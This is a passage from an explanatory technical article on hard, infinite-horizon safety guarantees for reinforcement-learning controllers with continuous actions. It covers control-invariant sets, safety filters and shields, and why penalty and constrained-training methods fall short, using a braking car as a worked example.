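# Hard safety guarantees over an infinite time horizon for reinforcement-learning planners with continuous actions

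## What does it mean for a controller to be safe for ever?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Engineers use RL to train controllers for cars, drones, robot arms and power grids, where an action is often a real number, such as an acceleration or a motor torque, rather than a choice from a fixed list. A hard safety guarantee for such a controller is a mathematical proof that a specified kind of failure will not happen. The guarantee has an infinite time horizon if it holds for all future time.

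Plain RL comes with no such proof. Wang and Althoff (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, write of the "inherent lack of safety guarantees" in model-free RL, which learns without a model of how the system moves. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), compares the guarantees of different learning methods and lists "none intrinsic" for model-free RL.

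### The agent, the failure set and three grades of safety

At each step, the learning program, or agent, observes the state of the system and picks an action. Its rule for picking is the policy, which is usually a neural network. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

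Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. The state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v. Every 0.1 s, the agent picks an action, which can be any acceleration from −8 m/s² (full braking) to, say, 3 m/s² (full throttle).

In an MDP, a crash is just another state, perhaps one with a poor reward, and nothing forbids the agent from entering it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a sixth part, the failure set, which contains the states that the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states with d below zero. The agent still maximises expected reward, but only among policies whose probability of never entering the failure set is exactly 1.

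Much safe RL research aims for a weaker guarantee than this. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. Under soft safety, training discourages violations by penalizing them or capping their expected total (the constrained MDP), but individual violations remain possible. Probabilistic safety means that the constraint holds with at least some stated probability. Hard safety means that it always holds. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses the same three levels and calls a method "provably safe" only if it meets the hard level both during and after training.

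In the middle grade, Brunke and colleagues apply the probability to each time step separately. A controller that is safe with probability 0.999 at every step has only a 55% chance of getting through one minute at ten steps a second, if failures are independent. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives a much stronger version, which bounds the probability of ever failing. Capping the probability of collision is also different from capping expected cost, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose one robot collides ten times in one episode out of a hundred, and another collides once in each of ten episodes out of a hundred. Both average 0.1 collisions per episode, but the chance of an episode with a collision is 1% for the first robot and 10% for the second.

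The right grade of safety depends on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues accept rare failures in a robot vacuum cleaner but not in a car. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard safety where one violation is catastrophic, such as in collisions or when aircraft attitude or grid voltage exceeds its limits. It notes that this requires an accurate model and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour.

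Even the hard grade of safety does not specify how long safety must last. Brunke and colleagues define this grade for time steps 0 to N, where N is finite. Krasowski and colleagues' central proposition covers the time until the end of the training episode, which may or may not be infinite. If the episode lasts 60 seconds, the proof does not cover anything after that.

### Why looking ahead a fixed time is not enough

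The car is travelling at 20 m/s towards the wall, which is 30 m away. At its braking limit of 8 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop, which takes 2.5 s.

A planner with a one-second horizon checks a plan to hold the speed constant. In that second the car covers 20 m without breaking any constraint, so the plan passes. The wall is then 10 m away, but the car needs 25 m to stop. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall about 0.56 s later at roughly 15.5 m/s.

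The car ended up in what roboticists call an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* introduced the term for states from which a collision eventually follows, whatever the system does next. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall, and notes that the region of such states grows with the square of the speed. At 40 m/s, the car in the earlier example would need 100 m to stop.

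A longer window sometimes solves the problem. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, studies the same one-dimensional braking problem and accepts a horizon equal to the stopping time if every obstacle stands still, since a stopped robot then stays safe. This horizon can be too short when obstacles move. If an object approaches at speed w, the robot must brake and then back away at least as fast. Assuming it can accelerate in reverse as hard as it brakes, it needs a distance of (v + w)²/(2 × 8), which is about 56 m instead of 25 m for an object approaching at 10 m/s. In general, an unavoidable collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future, so no fixed window is long enough for every case. Fraichard concludes that a robot should reason over an infinite horizon.

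Fraichard then checked whether the collision-avoidance methods of several working robots, including museum guides and an automated wheelchair, met this requirement and two others (that a robot take account of its own dynamics and of how other objects will move). Every method failed at least one. The wheelchair's method failed only the horizon requirement, because it ignored collisions beyond a chosen time. Yet these robots had run among crowds without noticeable collisions. Fraichard conjectured, as a provocation, that the people had avoided the robots. Because this is possible, a clean operating record doesn't prove that a controller is safe.

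### Staying inside a set

Control theory uses invariance to establish safety over infinitely many time steps, which can't be checked one at a time. A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some action keeps the next state in the set under any disturbance the model allows. If the system starts in such a set, some action keeps it there at the first step, and the same is true at every later step. If the set also contains no failure states, this single-step property is enough to show that the system can be kept safe for ever.

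For the car, the right set contains every state in which the remaining distance covers the stopping distance, d ≥ v²/16. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks by the distance travelled, so the margin d − v²/16 stays constant and the car never leaves the set, provided the brakes hold it once it has stopped. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 25 m, so the set includes the state at 30 m but not the one at 10 m, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

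Finding some control-invariant set is usually easy. For example, the set of all states in which the car stands still is control-invariant. But a useful controller needs a large set. Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return a robot that is safe because it never moves, and describe prototype self-driving cars that gave up on merging into a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp. A largest control-invariant set exists because the union of control-invariant sets is also control-invariant. From any state in the union, an action that keeps the system in one of the original sets also keeps it in the union. Oh and colleagues write Ω* for the largest control-invariant set that avoids failure.

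They also prove that no policy can avoid failure for ever with probability 1 from any state outside Ω*. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some policy does so from a state s outside Ω*, and let R be the set of all states from which that policy stays safe for ever with probability 1. R contains no failures. If the policy could take the system from a state in R to one outside R, it would run some risk of failing later, so the starting state would not belong in R. The policy therefore keeps the system inside R, which makes R control-invariant. The union of R and Ω* is then also control-invariant and free of failures, and it is larger than Ω* because it contains s. This contradicts the definition of Ω* as the largest such set.

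Oh and colleagues state this for stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. Allowing memory does not help. If R is the set of all states from which some policy succeeds, with or without memory, the same argument works, apart from a technicality about states on the edge of R.

If the wall were a gate that opens 99 times in 100, a car 10 m from the closed gate at 20 m/s would nearly always survive. It would still be outside Ω*, because Ω* requires safety with probability 1. A hard safety guarantee therefore excludes this car, although a probabilistic one could allow it.

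Ω* is hard to find for realistic systems. LaValle saw no practical way to determine accurately whether failure is already unavoidable from a given state. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* approximates a closely related set. It reports safety for unlimited time in two special cases but acknowledges that this is not possible in general.

### From safe states to safe actions

An agent stays in Ω* through the actions it chooses. The safe action set of a state contains the actions after which every possible next state is still in Ω*. Oh and colleagues show that a stationary policy is safe for all time from every state in Ω* if and only if it always picks actions from these sets. Infinite-horizon safety therefore reduces to checking whether each action is in the current state's safe action set, which a computer can do at each step.

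Place the car 27.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s and let it apply an acceleration a for 0.1 s. Its speed becomes 20 + 0.1a and its distance 25.5 − 0.005a. The new state lies in Ω* if

(20 + 0.1a)²/16 ≤ 25.5 − 0.005a,

which rearranges to a² + 408a − 800 ≤ 0. The positive root is about 1.95. The safe accelerations therefore run from −8 to about 1.95 m/s², and the car may even speed up a little. Because the car only moves forward, no collision can hide between the start and the end of the step. Hsu and colleagues warn that other systems need a separate check for this.

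The middle column below shows the same calculation at other distances. The right-hand column shows what remains if the designer allows only full braking (−8), constant speed (0) and mild acceleration (2).

| Distance to wall at 20 m/s | Safe accelerations, continuous (m/s²) | Safe entries from the list −8, 0, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | −8 only | −8 |
| 26 m | −8 to −3.96 | −8 |
| 27 m | −8 to 0 | −8, 0 |
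| 27.5 m | −8 to 1.95 | −8, 0 |
| 28 m | −8 to 3 (full throttle) | −8, 0, 2 |

An algorithm can test a finite list of actions one by one and remove those that fail, but with continuous actions it has to find where the safe region ends. For the car, that meant solving one quadratic inequality. A machine with several actuators has a safe region in several dimensions, and the actuators interact. For example, how much thrust one rotor of a drone may add depends on what the other rotors are doing. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) represent such regions with convex shapes such as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points that can be reached from a centre point by moving some distance along each of several line segments. They chose their test problems partly because they could work out suitable action sets for them, which, they admit, "is not trivial in practice".

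Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that deriving the safe actions from the safe states can be computationally intractable, even when the safe states form a convex set. Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. They use a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary, so it may reject some safe actions.

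Stolz and colleagues object that replacing the continuous range of actions with a finite list might prevent the agent from learning the best policy. In the table, for example, the list leaves only full braking at 26 m, although half as much would be enough. A finer list solves this for the car but not for a robot arm with seven joints, where even ten levels per joint make ten million combinations to test at every step.

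An algorithm can save computation by testing only the action that the agent proposes, rather than computing the whole set of safe actions, and switching to a fixed fallback if the test fails. Krasowski and colleagues regard this as the only feasible option when time is short and the situation complex. The drawback is that the fallback can change the action far more than necessary. An agent that proposes 2 m/s² at 27.5 m gets full braking, even though 1.95 m/s² would have been safe.

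Disturbances shrink the set further. Suppose that wind or a slope can add or subtract up to 0.5 m/s². The car can then count on only 7.5 m/s² of braking, its stopping distance rises to 26.7 m, and at 27.5 m the safe accelerations run from −8 to −4.84 m/s². With this fairly small disturbance, the car can no longer safely speed up or even hold its speed. Krasowski and colleagues note that hard guarantees are generally unattainable unless the disturbance is bounded. Hsu and colleagues reject the complaint that such proofs promise absolute safety, because a proof covers only a named class of failures under stated operating conditions.

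### Filtering the actions or proving the policy

A safety filter uses the safe action set to check each action the agent proposes before it reaches the machine, and changes the action when necessary. A shield does the same job, but engineers compute it from a finite model of the system. Hsu and colleagues call a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it steps in only when the proposed action would take the system out of Ω*.

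Suppose an agent that has learned nothing starts 30 m from the wall and always requests constant speed. A perfect filter allows this for two steps, which bring the car to 28 m and then 26 m. At 26 m, the filter requires braking of at least 3.96 m/s². If the car brakes at exactly that rate, it reaches the edge of the safe set, and the filter then allows only full braking until the car stops at the wall. The car stays safe despite the useless policy because the proof concerns the filter, not the neural network. The proof therefore also holds during training, when the policy changes constantly and the agent takes random actions.

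The alternative is to prove the trained policy itself safe. An engineer freezes the network, treats car and network as one system, and shows that this system never leaves some safe set, which Schoellig and colleagues call forward invariant. This is a stronger requirement than control invariance, because the action the network picks must keep the system in the set in every one of infinitely many states, whereas control invariance requires only that such an action exist in each state. Retraining the network also voids the proof, and the method gives no protection during training, so Krasowski and colleagues exclude work that only verifies finished policies from their survey.

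One practical advantage of a verified policy is that it needs no extra component at run time. *Physical AI* (2026) stresses that a filter must produce its output before each control deadline, use sufficiently fresh state estimates, and have a feasible alternative ready. If the car's filter takes 0.2 s to respond, the car moves another 4 m towards the wall in that time.

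## Where was the gap stated, and how wide is it?

Wang and Althoff stated the gap in the introduction to their 2023 article on automated vehicles. They cite a review of safe RL for motion planners, the programs that decide where and how fast a car will drive over the next few seconds. They then write that, to the best of their knowledge, "none of the existing works offers a hard safety guarantee" to "RL-based planners with continuous action spaces for an infinite time horizon". They add that nobody had compared verification techniques for safe RL.

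### What earlier work on vehicles guaranteed

Wang and Althoff support the claim with a table of 29 earlier works on safe RL for automated vehicles. In 23 of these the agent picks from a finite list of actions, and in six it has a continuous action space. Sorting the works by the guarantee that Wang and Althoff credit them with gives these counts:

| Guarantee | Finite list of actions | Continuous actions |
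|---|---|---|
| For an infinite time | 4 | 0 |
| For the considered horizon | 2 | 2 |
| For one time step | 0 | 2 |
| With a certain probability | 3 | 0 |
| Only for an accurate or a linearised model | 2 | 0 |
| None | 12 | 2 |

The four works in the top row date from 2018 to 2022, and three concern highways and one concerns intersections. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles* (Krasowski, 2024) explains how two of them work. The agent makes a high-level choice, such as changing lane or staying in lane, and a conventional planner turns it into a trajectory. A verifier removes every choice whose trajectory could collide with another vehicle or would take the car out of the states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. If no choice remains, a fail-safe planner takes over. The car still steers and brakes on a continuous scale, and only the learned decision is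 discrete. Wang and Althoff object that this design often needs the extra planner and that limiting the agent to a finite list of choices can reduce performance.

Among the six works with continuous actions, they single out two as closest to their own, both co-authored by Wang. The 2022 work uses control barrier functions, applies only to highways, and guarantees safety for one time step. The 2023 work computes reachable sets for general nonlinear systems, but for cars it rules out collisions only until the end of the planning horizon. Its set computations were also inefficient for driving, so the safety shield ran only after training.

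### Traffic, or all reinforcement learning?

Wang and Althoff do not mention cars in their sentence about the gap, so a reader could take it as a claim about all RL with continuous actions. That broader claim is wrong, because control researchers had been combining learning programs with invariant sets and backup plans for years. Wang and Althoff do not cite the main examples of that work.

Some of this earlier work does fall short of a hard guarantee. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) handles continuous states and actions, but its guarantees hold only with high probability. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) promise safety from the start of training. However, their method starts with a possibly poor model and keeps learning the dynamics as it runs, so the guarantee depends on how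 well the method accounts for the remaining model error.

Other methods aim at safety for all time:

- In 2018, Fisac and colleagues published a general safety framework based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which finds a set of safe states by computing backwards in time. As Krasowski describes it, a fail-safe controller steps in whenever the agent's action would take the system out of that set.
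- The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) accepts an action only if it can find a plan that leads to a terminal safe set. Otherwise it follows its last good plan.
- In 2019, Bastani proposed model predictive shielding, which lets the learned policy act only while a backup policy could still bring the system to safety.

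In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) describe predictive safety filters as ensuring safety "for all future time steps", but warn that minor deviations from the model can make a filter fail. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites all three methods as earlier work.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, came closer still to Wang and Althoff's problem, because they tested their filter on a car that follows another car. The filter assumes a linear model with a bounded disturbance. Before training, a program works backwards from the failure set, X₀. It forms X₁ by adding every state from which, whatever the controller does, some disturbance can push the system into X₀ at the next step. It repeats this to get X₂, X₃ and so on. The states in none of these sets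 make up the safe set, which is control-invariant. At each time step, the filter picks the action closest to the agent's proposal that keeps the next state in the safe set under every allowed disturbance.

In the test, the following car can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s². The lead car's acceleration, at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction, is treated as the disturbance. The following car must stay one to two seconds behind the lead car. In 20 experiments, the filtered agent never left this range during training. An unfiltered agent left it often at first and still did occasionally after training.

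Even so, the test does not quite meet Wang and Althoff's standard. The exact safe set requires the limit of the backward sequence, but Li and colleagues stopped at the tenth set. This ensures only that failure is avoidable for ten steps, or five seconds, unless the sequence had already stopped growing. To save computation, they also had the agent choose from a finite list of actions, although the filter corrects its choices on a continuous scale and the method works without the list. The limit of 1.5 m/s² comes from a standard record of typical city driving, and a lead car in an emergency would brake much harder.

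Wang and Althoff also co-wrote the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, which contains another counterexample to the wide reading. Its experiments include agents with continuous actions that balance an inverted pendulum and stabilise a two-dimensional quadrotor. For these tasks, Krasowski and colleagues computed a control-invariant set and checked every action against it. This gives safety for unlimited time within the model, although the problems are much smaller than driving.

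### Plans that end in a stop

Wang and Althoff list two continuous-action works as safe for "the considered horizon", but one of them, *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021), guarantees safety with no time limit among stationary obstacles. Every plan ends with the robot at rest, and if the robot cannot find a new safe plan in time, it completes the old one and stays where it is. Shao and colleagues use the term "persistent safety".

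Their theorem depends on a bound on how far the robot can stray from its plan. They estimate this bound by simulating extreme cases, but their proof that the largest error occurs in those cases covers only a simplified one-dimensional actuator. If the bound holds, a learned planner with continuous actions already had a safety guarantee over an infinite time horizon in 2021, provided nothing else moved.

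A car that stops in its lane on a highway may be hit from behind, so stopping isn't enough to guarantee safety there. Shao and colleagues excluded moving obstacles because no robot can guarantee safety against others that may act maliciously. Wang and Althoff avoid this difficulty by aiming for legal safety, which assumes that other road users obey the traffic rules.

Wang and Althoff's claim therefore holds up much better if it is limited to planners in traffic than if it is read more widely. In 2023, the field still lacked a learned planner with continuous actions whose plans always ended in a state that would remain safe while several other vehicles moved and changed lanes around it. They proposed such a planner in the same article.

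### What researchers have found missing since

The survey by Krasowski and colleagues covers model-free RL methods whose safety proofs rest on a separate model of all safety-relevant behaviour. Its central proposition guarantees safety only until the end of the episode. If the episode is finite, its last state must meet the safety specification, but no safe action need exist from there. A "provably safe" episode could therefore end with a car 10 m from a wall, travelling at 20 m/s and no longer able to avoid a crash. The survey describes how to prevent this by either keeping the system in a control-invariant set or making every predicted trajectory end in a safe terminal set.

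Walter and colleagues (2025) cite the same proposition but state the requirement for an infinite sequence of actions. They assume that such a sequence exists from every safe state, so anyone who applies their method must first find a set of states for which this holds.

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) mainly address the risk that a shield reaches a state where no action meets all its requirements. They call a shield proper if it can offer a safe action in every state, and write that ensuring this in continuous spaces "remains an open challenge". A 2018 method could construct proper shields, but only for discrete states and actions. Kim and colleagues extend the idea to real-valued states and actions. Before deployment, a solver checks that for every possible observation, some action satisfies the written requirements.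 In general such a check may never finish, but they prove that it can always be completed for a certain class of requirements, assuming deterministic dynamics. Li and colleagues' action governor had already offered a permitted action at every step for linear models, but only from states inside its safe set.

Even a proper shield can allow unsafe actions if its requirements are too weak. Kim and colleagues illustrate their shield with an agent that moves along a line and must never go below zero. Their simplified rule forbids steps below −1 whenever the position is less than 1. An agent at 0.5 can obey this rule, take a step of −0.8 and end up at −0.3.

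Krasowski sees the complexity of the rules as the open problem. The dissertation calls for efficient, general planners with continuous states and actions that always comply with complex traffic rules among moving road users. One of its experiments shows why avoiding collisions is not enough. At urban intersections, the verified car caused no collisions but reached its goal much less often, because the verifier did not account for right-of-way rules and the car waited until the intersection was certain to be free.

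In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) take it for granted that a policy with continuous actions can be safe at every future step. They focus on scaling to larger systems, because constructing and verifying control-invariant sets becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows. They assume known, deterministic dynamics and test their method on systems with up to ten state variables, a range in which they say earlier provably safe methods struggle or become impractical. Five years earlier, Shao and colleagues had reported results for a drone with 12 state variables, but they planned with a simpler model and estimated its error by sampling. The number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

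Some researchers still avoid continuous actions. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) trains a quadcopter to hover using a finite set of actions, each certified to keep the system inside the safe set, so the agent can choose any of them without a safety filter.

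## Why do penalties and constrained training not give a hard guarantee?

Most safe RL methods let the agent choose any action and rely on training to teach it safe ones. They handle continuous actions easily and need no control-invariant set, but they do not prove that the trained policy is safe.

### A budget for average cost

The usual model for this kind of training is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost function and a budget to an MDP. The cost might be 1 for every step spent in the failure set and 0 otherwise. The agent's task is to

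maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where d is the budget and E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still have disastrous episodes, as in the earlier comparison of two robots. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example where the limit is 25. A policy has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten, so its average cost is 10. If a cost of 100 stands for a crash, this policy crashes in one episode out of ten, and it could crash in one out of four and still comply.

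Many CMDPs also discount future costs, so a crash far in the future barely counts toward the budget. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 1,000 counts about 0.00004 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) times as much as a crash at the start. A car that makes ten decisions a second and always crashes after 100 seconds would therefore meet a budget of 0.0001. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the related objection that the budget applies only from the initial state, so low costs early in an episode can offset high costs later.

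A budget of zero removes these loopholes. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if every episode has zero cost, apart from events of probability zero. A CMDP can therefore express hard safety, but it is difficult to show that training has found a policy that meets this budget.

### Penalties for failure

The simplest training method subtracts a penalty p from the reward whenever the system fails. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can work in principle for deterministic systems in which every state outside Ω*, the largest control-invariant set without failures, leads to failure within some fixed number of steps T. For such a system, every optimal policy is safe from every state in Ω* if p exceeds some finite threshold.

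The proof compares the value of states inside and outside Ω*. From a state outside, the system must fail within T steps, so the penalty counts with a weight of at least γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the value of that state is at most

(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − pγᵀ.

A large enough p pushes this below the value of every state in Ω*, and an optimal policy then never leaves Ω*.

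Suppose the car from the earlier example has a top speed of 40 m/s. If it can no longer stop in time, it hits the wall within 5 seconds, or 50 steps, even under full braking. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula of Massiani and colleagues gives a sufficient penalty of about 68 for γ = 0.99 and about 2,150 for γ = 0.9. The penalty is larger for γ = 0.9 because the agent gives much less weight to a crash 50 steps away.

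The theorem applies to exactly optimal policies, but training produces a neural network that approximates one from a limited number of trials. Massiani and colleagues leave approximation errors aside, and they warn that a very large penalty can hamper exploration or make the problem numerically ill-conditioned. The penalty can be hard to choose in practice. In one task from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a smaller region. With a penalty coefficient of 1 it violated that limit heavily, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

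Some algorithms also change the optimal policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which is popular for continuous actions, rewards the agent for acting randomly. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Viability of Future Actions* that, for finite sets of states and actions, no finite penalty exactly recovers the constrained problem when this reward is included, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones. Above some finite penalty, however, the most probable action in each state is safe.

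Penalties do not make the training itself safe either, since the agent has to fail repeatedly before it learns what to avoid.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

Lagrangian methods spare the designer the choice of a penalty. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and the program adjusts λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (estimated average cost − d)),

where α is a small step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. The price rises while the agent overspends and can fall once the agent is within budget.

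The penalty weight often adjusts too late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that it oscillates and overshoots, so the agent breaks the constraint during training. They reduced the problem by making the weight also respond to the current violation and its rate of change. At best, the standard method guarantees compliance only after training converges, and Tetteh and Fleming note that with neural networks it does not guarantee that the constraint holds even on average.

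Even the best choice of penalty does not guarantee that an agent stays within its failure limit when that limit is above zero. Massiani and colleagues give an example with a safe action that earns nothing and a fatal action that earns a reward. The agent may choose the fatal action up to 10% of the time. Only one penalty makes choosing it 10% of the time optimal, but that penalty exactly cancels the action's reward, so a policy that always fails scores just as well.

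With a budget of zero, the update rule above can never lower the penalty weight, because the average cost is never negative. The method then amounts to a penalty that grows until the sampled episodes contain no failures, and failures too rare to appear in those samples have no effect on it.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, aims to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. At each update, it runs the current policy and estimates how small changes to the network would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change that most improves the reward, subject to two limits: the estimated cost must stay within d, and the new policy must stay close to the old one. A number δ caps the average distance between their action probabilities. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

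d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, when the new policy picks one action and the old policy picks the rest.

This theorem is proven, but it only bounds an average, and the bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out no policy once ε exceeds about 0.07. The working algorithm also departs from the theorem by using sampled estimates and a linear approximation of the cost, so an update can exceed the budget. CPO then takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), the approximations often lead to such infeasible updates.

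Tetteh and Fleming tested policies trained with five standard algorithms on a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Four of the algorithms, including three Lagrangian methods, exceeded the limit even on average, with mean costs of 47 to 55. The fifth, CPO, had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, and it earned little reward.

Some methods target the bad episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) lets the agent observe how much of its budget remains. On a simulated driving task, its 99th-percentile episode cost was zero, compared with 73 for CPO. When Tetteh and Fleming tried the same idea on their navigation task, the reward collapsed and the worst episodes stayed far over budget. With several other methods, they brought the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within budget on two simulated running tasks. But this is still an average, so single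 episodes can exceed the budget.

### Correcting one step at a time

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted to prevent violations in every state the agent visits, including during training. They considered CPO unsuitable because it limits costs only in expectation. Their safety layer corrects the policy's actions one at a time, before they reach the machine.

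The layer monitors safety signals, such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit C. Before RL training starts, a small neural network learns from random trial actions how sensitive a signal is to each component of the action. If c is the present value of the signal and g the learned vector of sensitivities, the predicted next value is c + g·a. When the policy proposes an action μ that would exceed the limit, the layer makes the smallest change that brings the prediction back to it:

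a = μ − λg, with λ = max(0, (c + g·μ − C)/(g·g)).

This λ is the size of the correction and is unrelated to the penalty weight in Lagrangian training. The formula takes a few arithmetic operations, so continuous actions pose no difficulty, but it assumes at most one limit is active at a time.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball in a box and two with a spaceship between walls. With the layer, the agent never violated a constraint in ten training runs per task. When they instead penalised the agent for approaching the walls, it violated constraints in a significant share of episodes at each of the six margins they tried.

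The layer checks only one step ahead, so it has the same weakness as a planner with a fixed horizon. Even with a perfect one-step model, it would accept the first 15 steps of an agent that holds 20 m/s from 30 m away. Each step covers 2 m, so these steps bring the car to the wall at full speed. Preventing the crash at the next step would then require an acceleration of −400 m/s². This is fifty times what the brakes can deliver, but the layer can still request it because its formula does not include any limits on the action.

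Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their goal may be intractable when actions have long-term effects. They restrict the method to systems where correcting one or a few actions is enough, and they set the limits a small margin inside the true boundary to allow for inertia. For the car, this margin would have to equal the stopping distance at every speed. Computing it amounts to computing the control-invariant set, which the method was meant to avoid.

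Even with the right margin, the proof would need a bound on the learned model's error, which Dalal and colleagues do not give. Their model predicts no change in the signal when the action is zero, although a car at constant speed keeps getting closer to the wall. Lower prediction error also did not necessarily produce a better safety layer. In their experiments, a model trained on random trials that held one action for a whole episode predicted more accurately than one trained on trials that changed the action at every step, but its safety layer performed worse.

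### How safe are the trained policies?

In their 2026 experiments, Yun and colleagues tested their own provably safe method alongside penalties, a Lagrangian method and CPO. In the first task, a simple model of a vehicle follows a sine curve that swings 2.5 m to either side of the lane's centre but must stay within 1.8 m of it. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables follows a loop that peaks at 3.5 m but must stay below a 3 m ceiling. Both tasks therefore reward the agent for approaching or crossing the limit.

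Each method produced ten networks from different random seeds, and each network ran for 1,000 episodes. The penalties were 1 and 1,000 for each step outside the safe set. The Lagrangian method and CPO had a cost limit of zero, so they did not fail because the limit allowed some violations.

| Training method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
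|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

Results varied widely between seeds. On the vehicle task, the Lagrangian method and CPO each produced at least one network that was never safe in 1,000 episodes. CPO was safer than the Lagrangian method on both tasks, but *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with other simulated robots, found Lagrangian methods the safest. A method's safety on one set of tasks therefore doesn't reliably predict its safety on another.

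The high penalty produced no failures in the vehicle tests, but those tests can't rule out a small failure rate. A network that completes 1,000 independent episodes without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3% per episode, at 95% confidence. Each episode lasts 20 seconds, so that rate would mean a failure about every two hours. The tests also cover only one reference curve and one range of starting states. With the same penalty, the quadrotor went above the ceiling in about one episode in a thousand, though by no more than 4 mm.

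The vehicle also drove cautiously to achieve its perfect record. Its typical sideways error was 1.11 m, about twice the 0.53 m that Yun and colleagues' own method achieved with no violations. A vehicle that ignored the curve and stayed in the middle of the lane would have an error of about 1.77 m. The high penalty was still a better choice here than the two constrained methods, and is much simpler to implement.

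An advantage of all these training methods is that the designer doesn't need a model of the dynamics. The methods learn from experience in a simulator or on the real machine, with a cost signal marking failures. They can therefore work on systems for which computing a control-invariant set would be very hard. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 102 state variables and kept its average cost close to the limit. Yun and colleagues' proof does need a model, which they consider reasonable because formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of how the system moves.

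## Do shields built on finite models work for continuous actions?

A shield protects an agent throughout training and indefinitely afterward, but the designer must supply a model of the system. In the original method, the model must have finitely many states and the agent finitely many actions. A fine enough grid can in principle extend the proof to continuous actions, but only for systems with few state variables. Other extensions require the designer to find an invariant set or accept some probability of failure.

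### How to compute a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields to RL. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Every second, a controller opens or closes the inlet valve. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while 0 to 1 litres flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The shield takes four steps to compute:

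1. A program translates the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one observation and one action at a time. It keeps track of how long the valve has held its setting and enters an error state if the controller breaks a rule.
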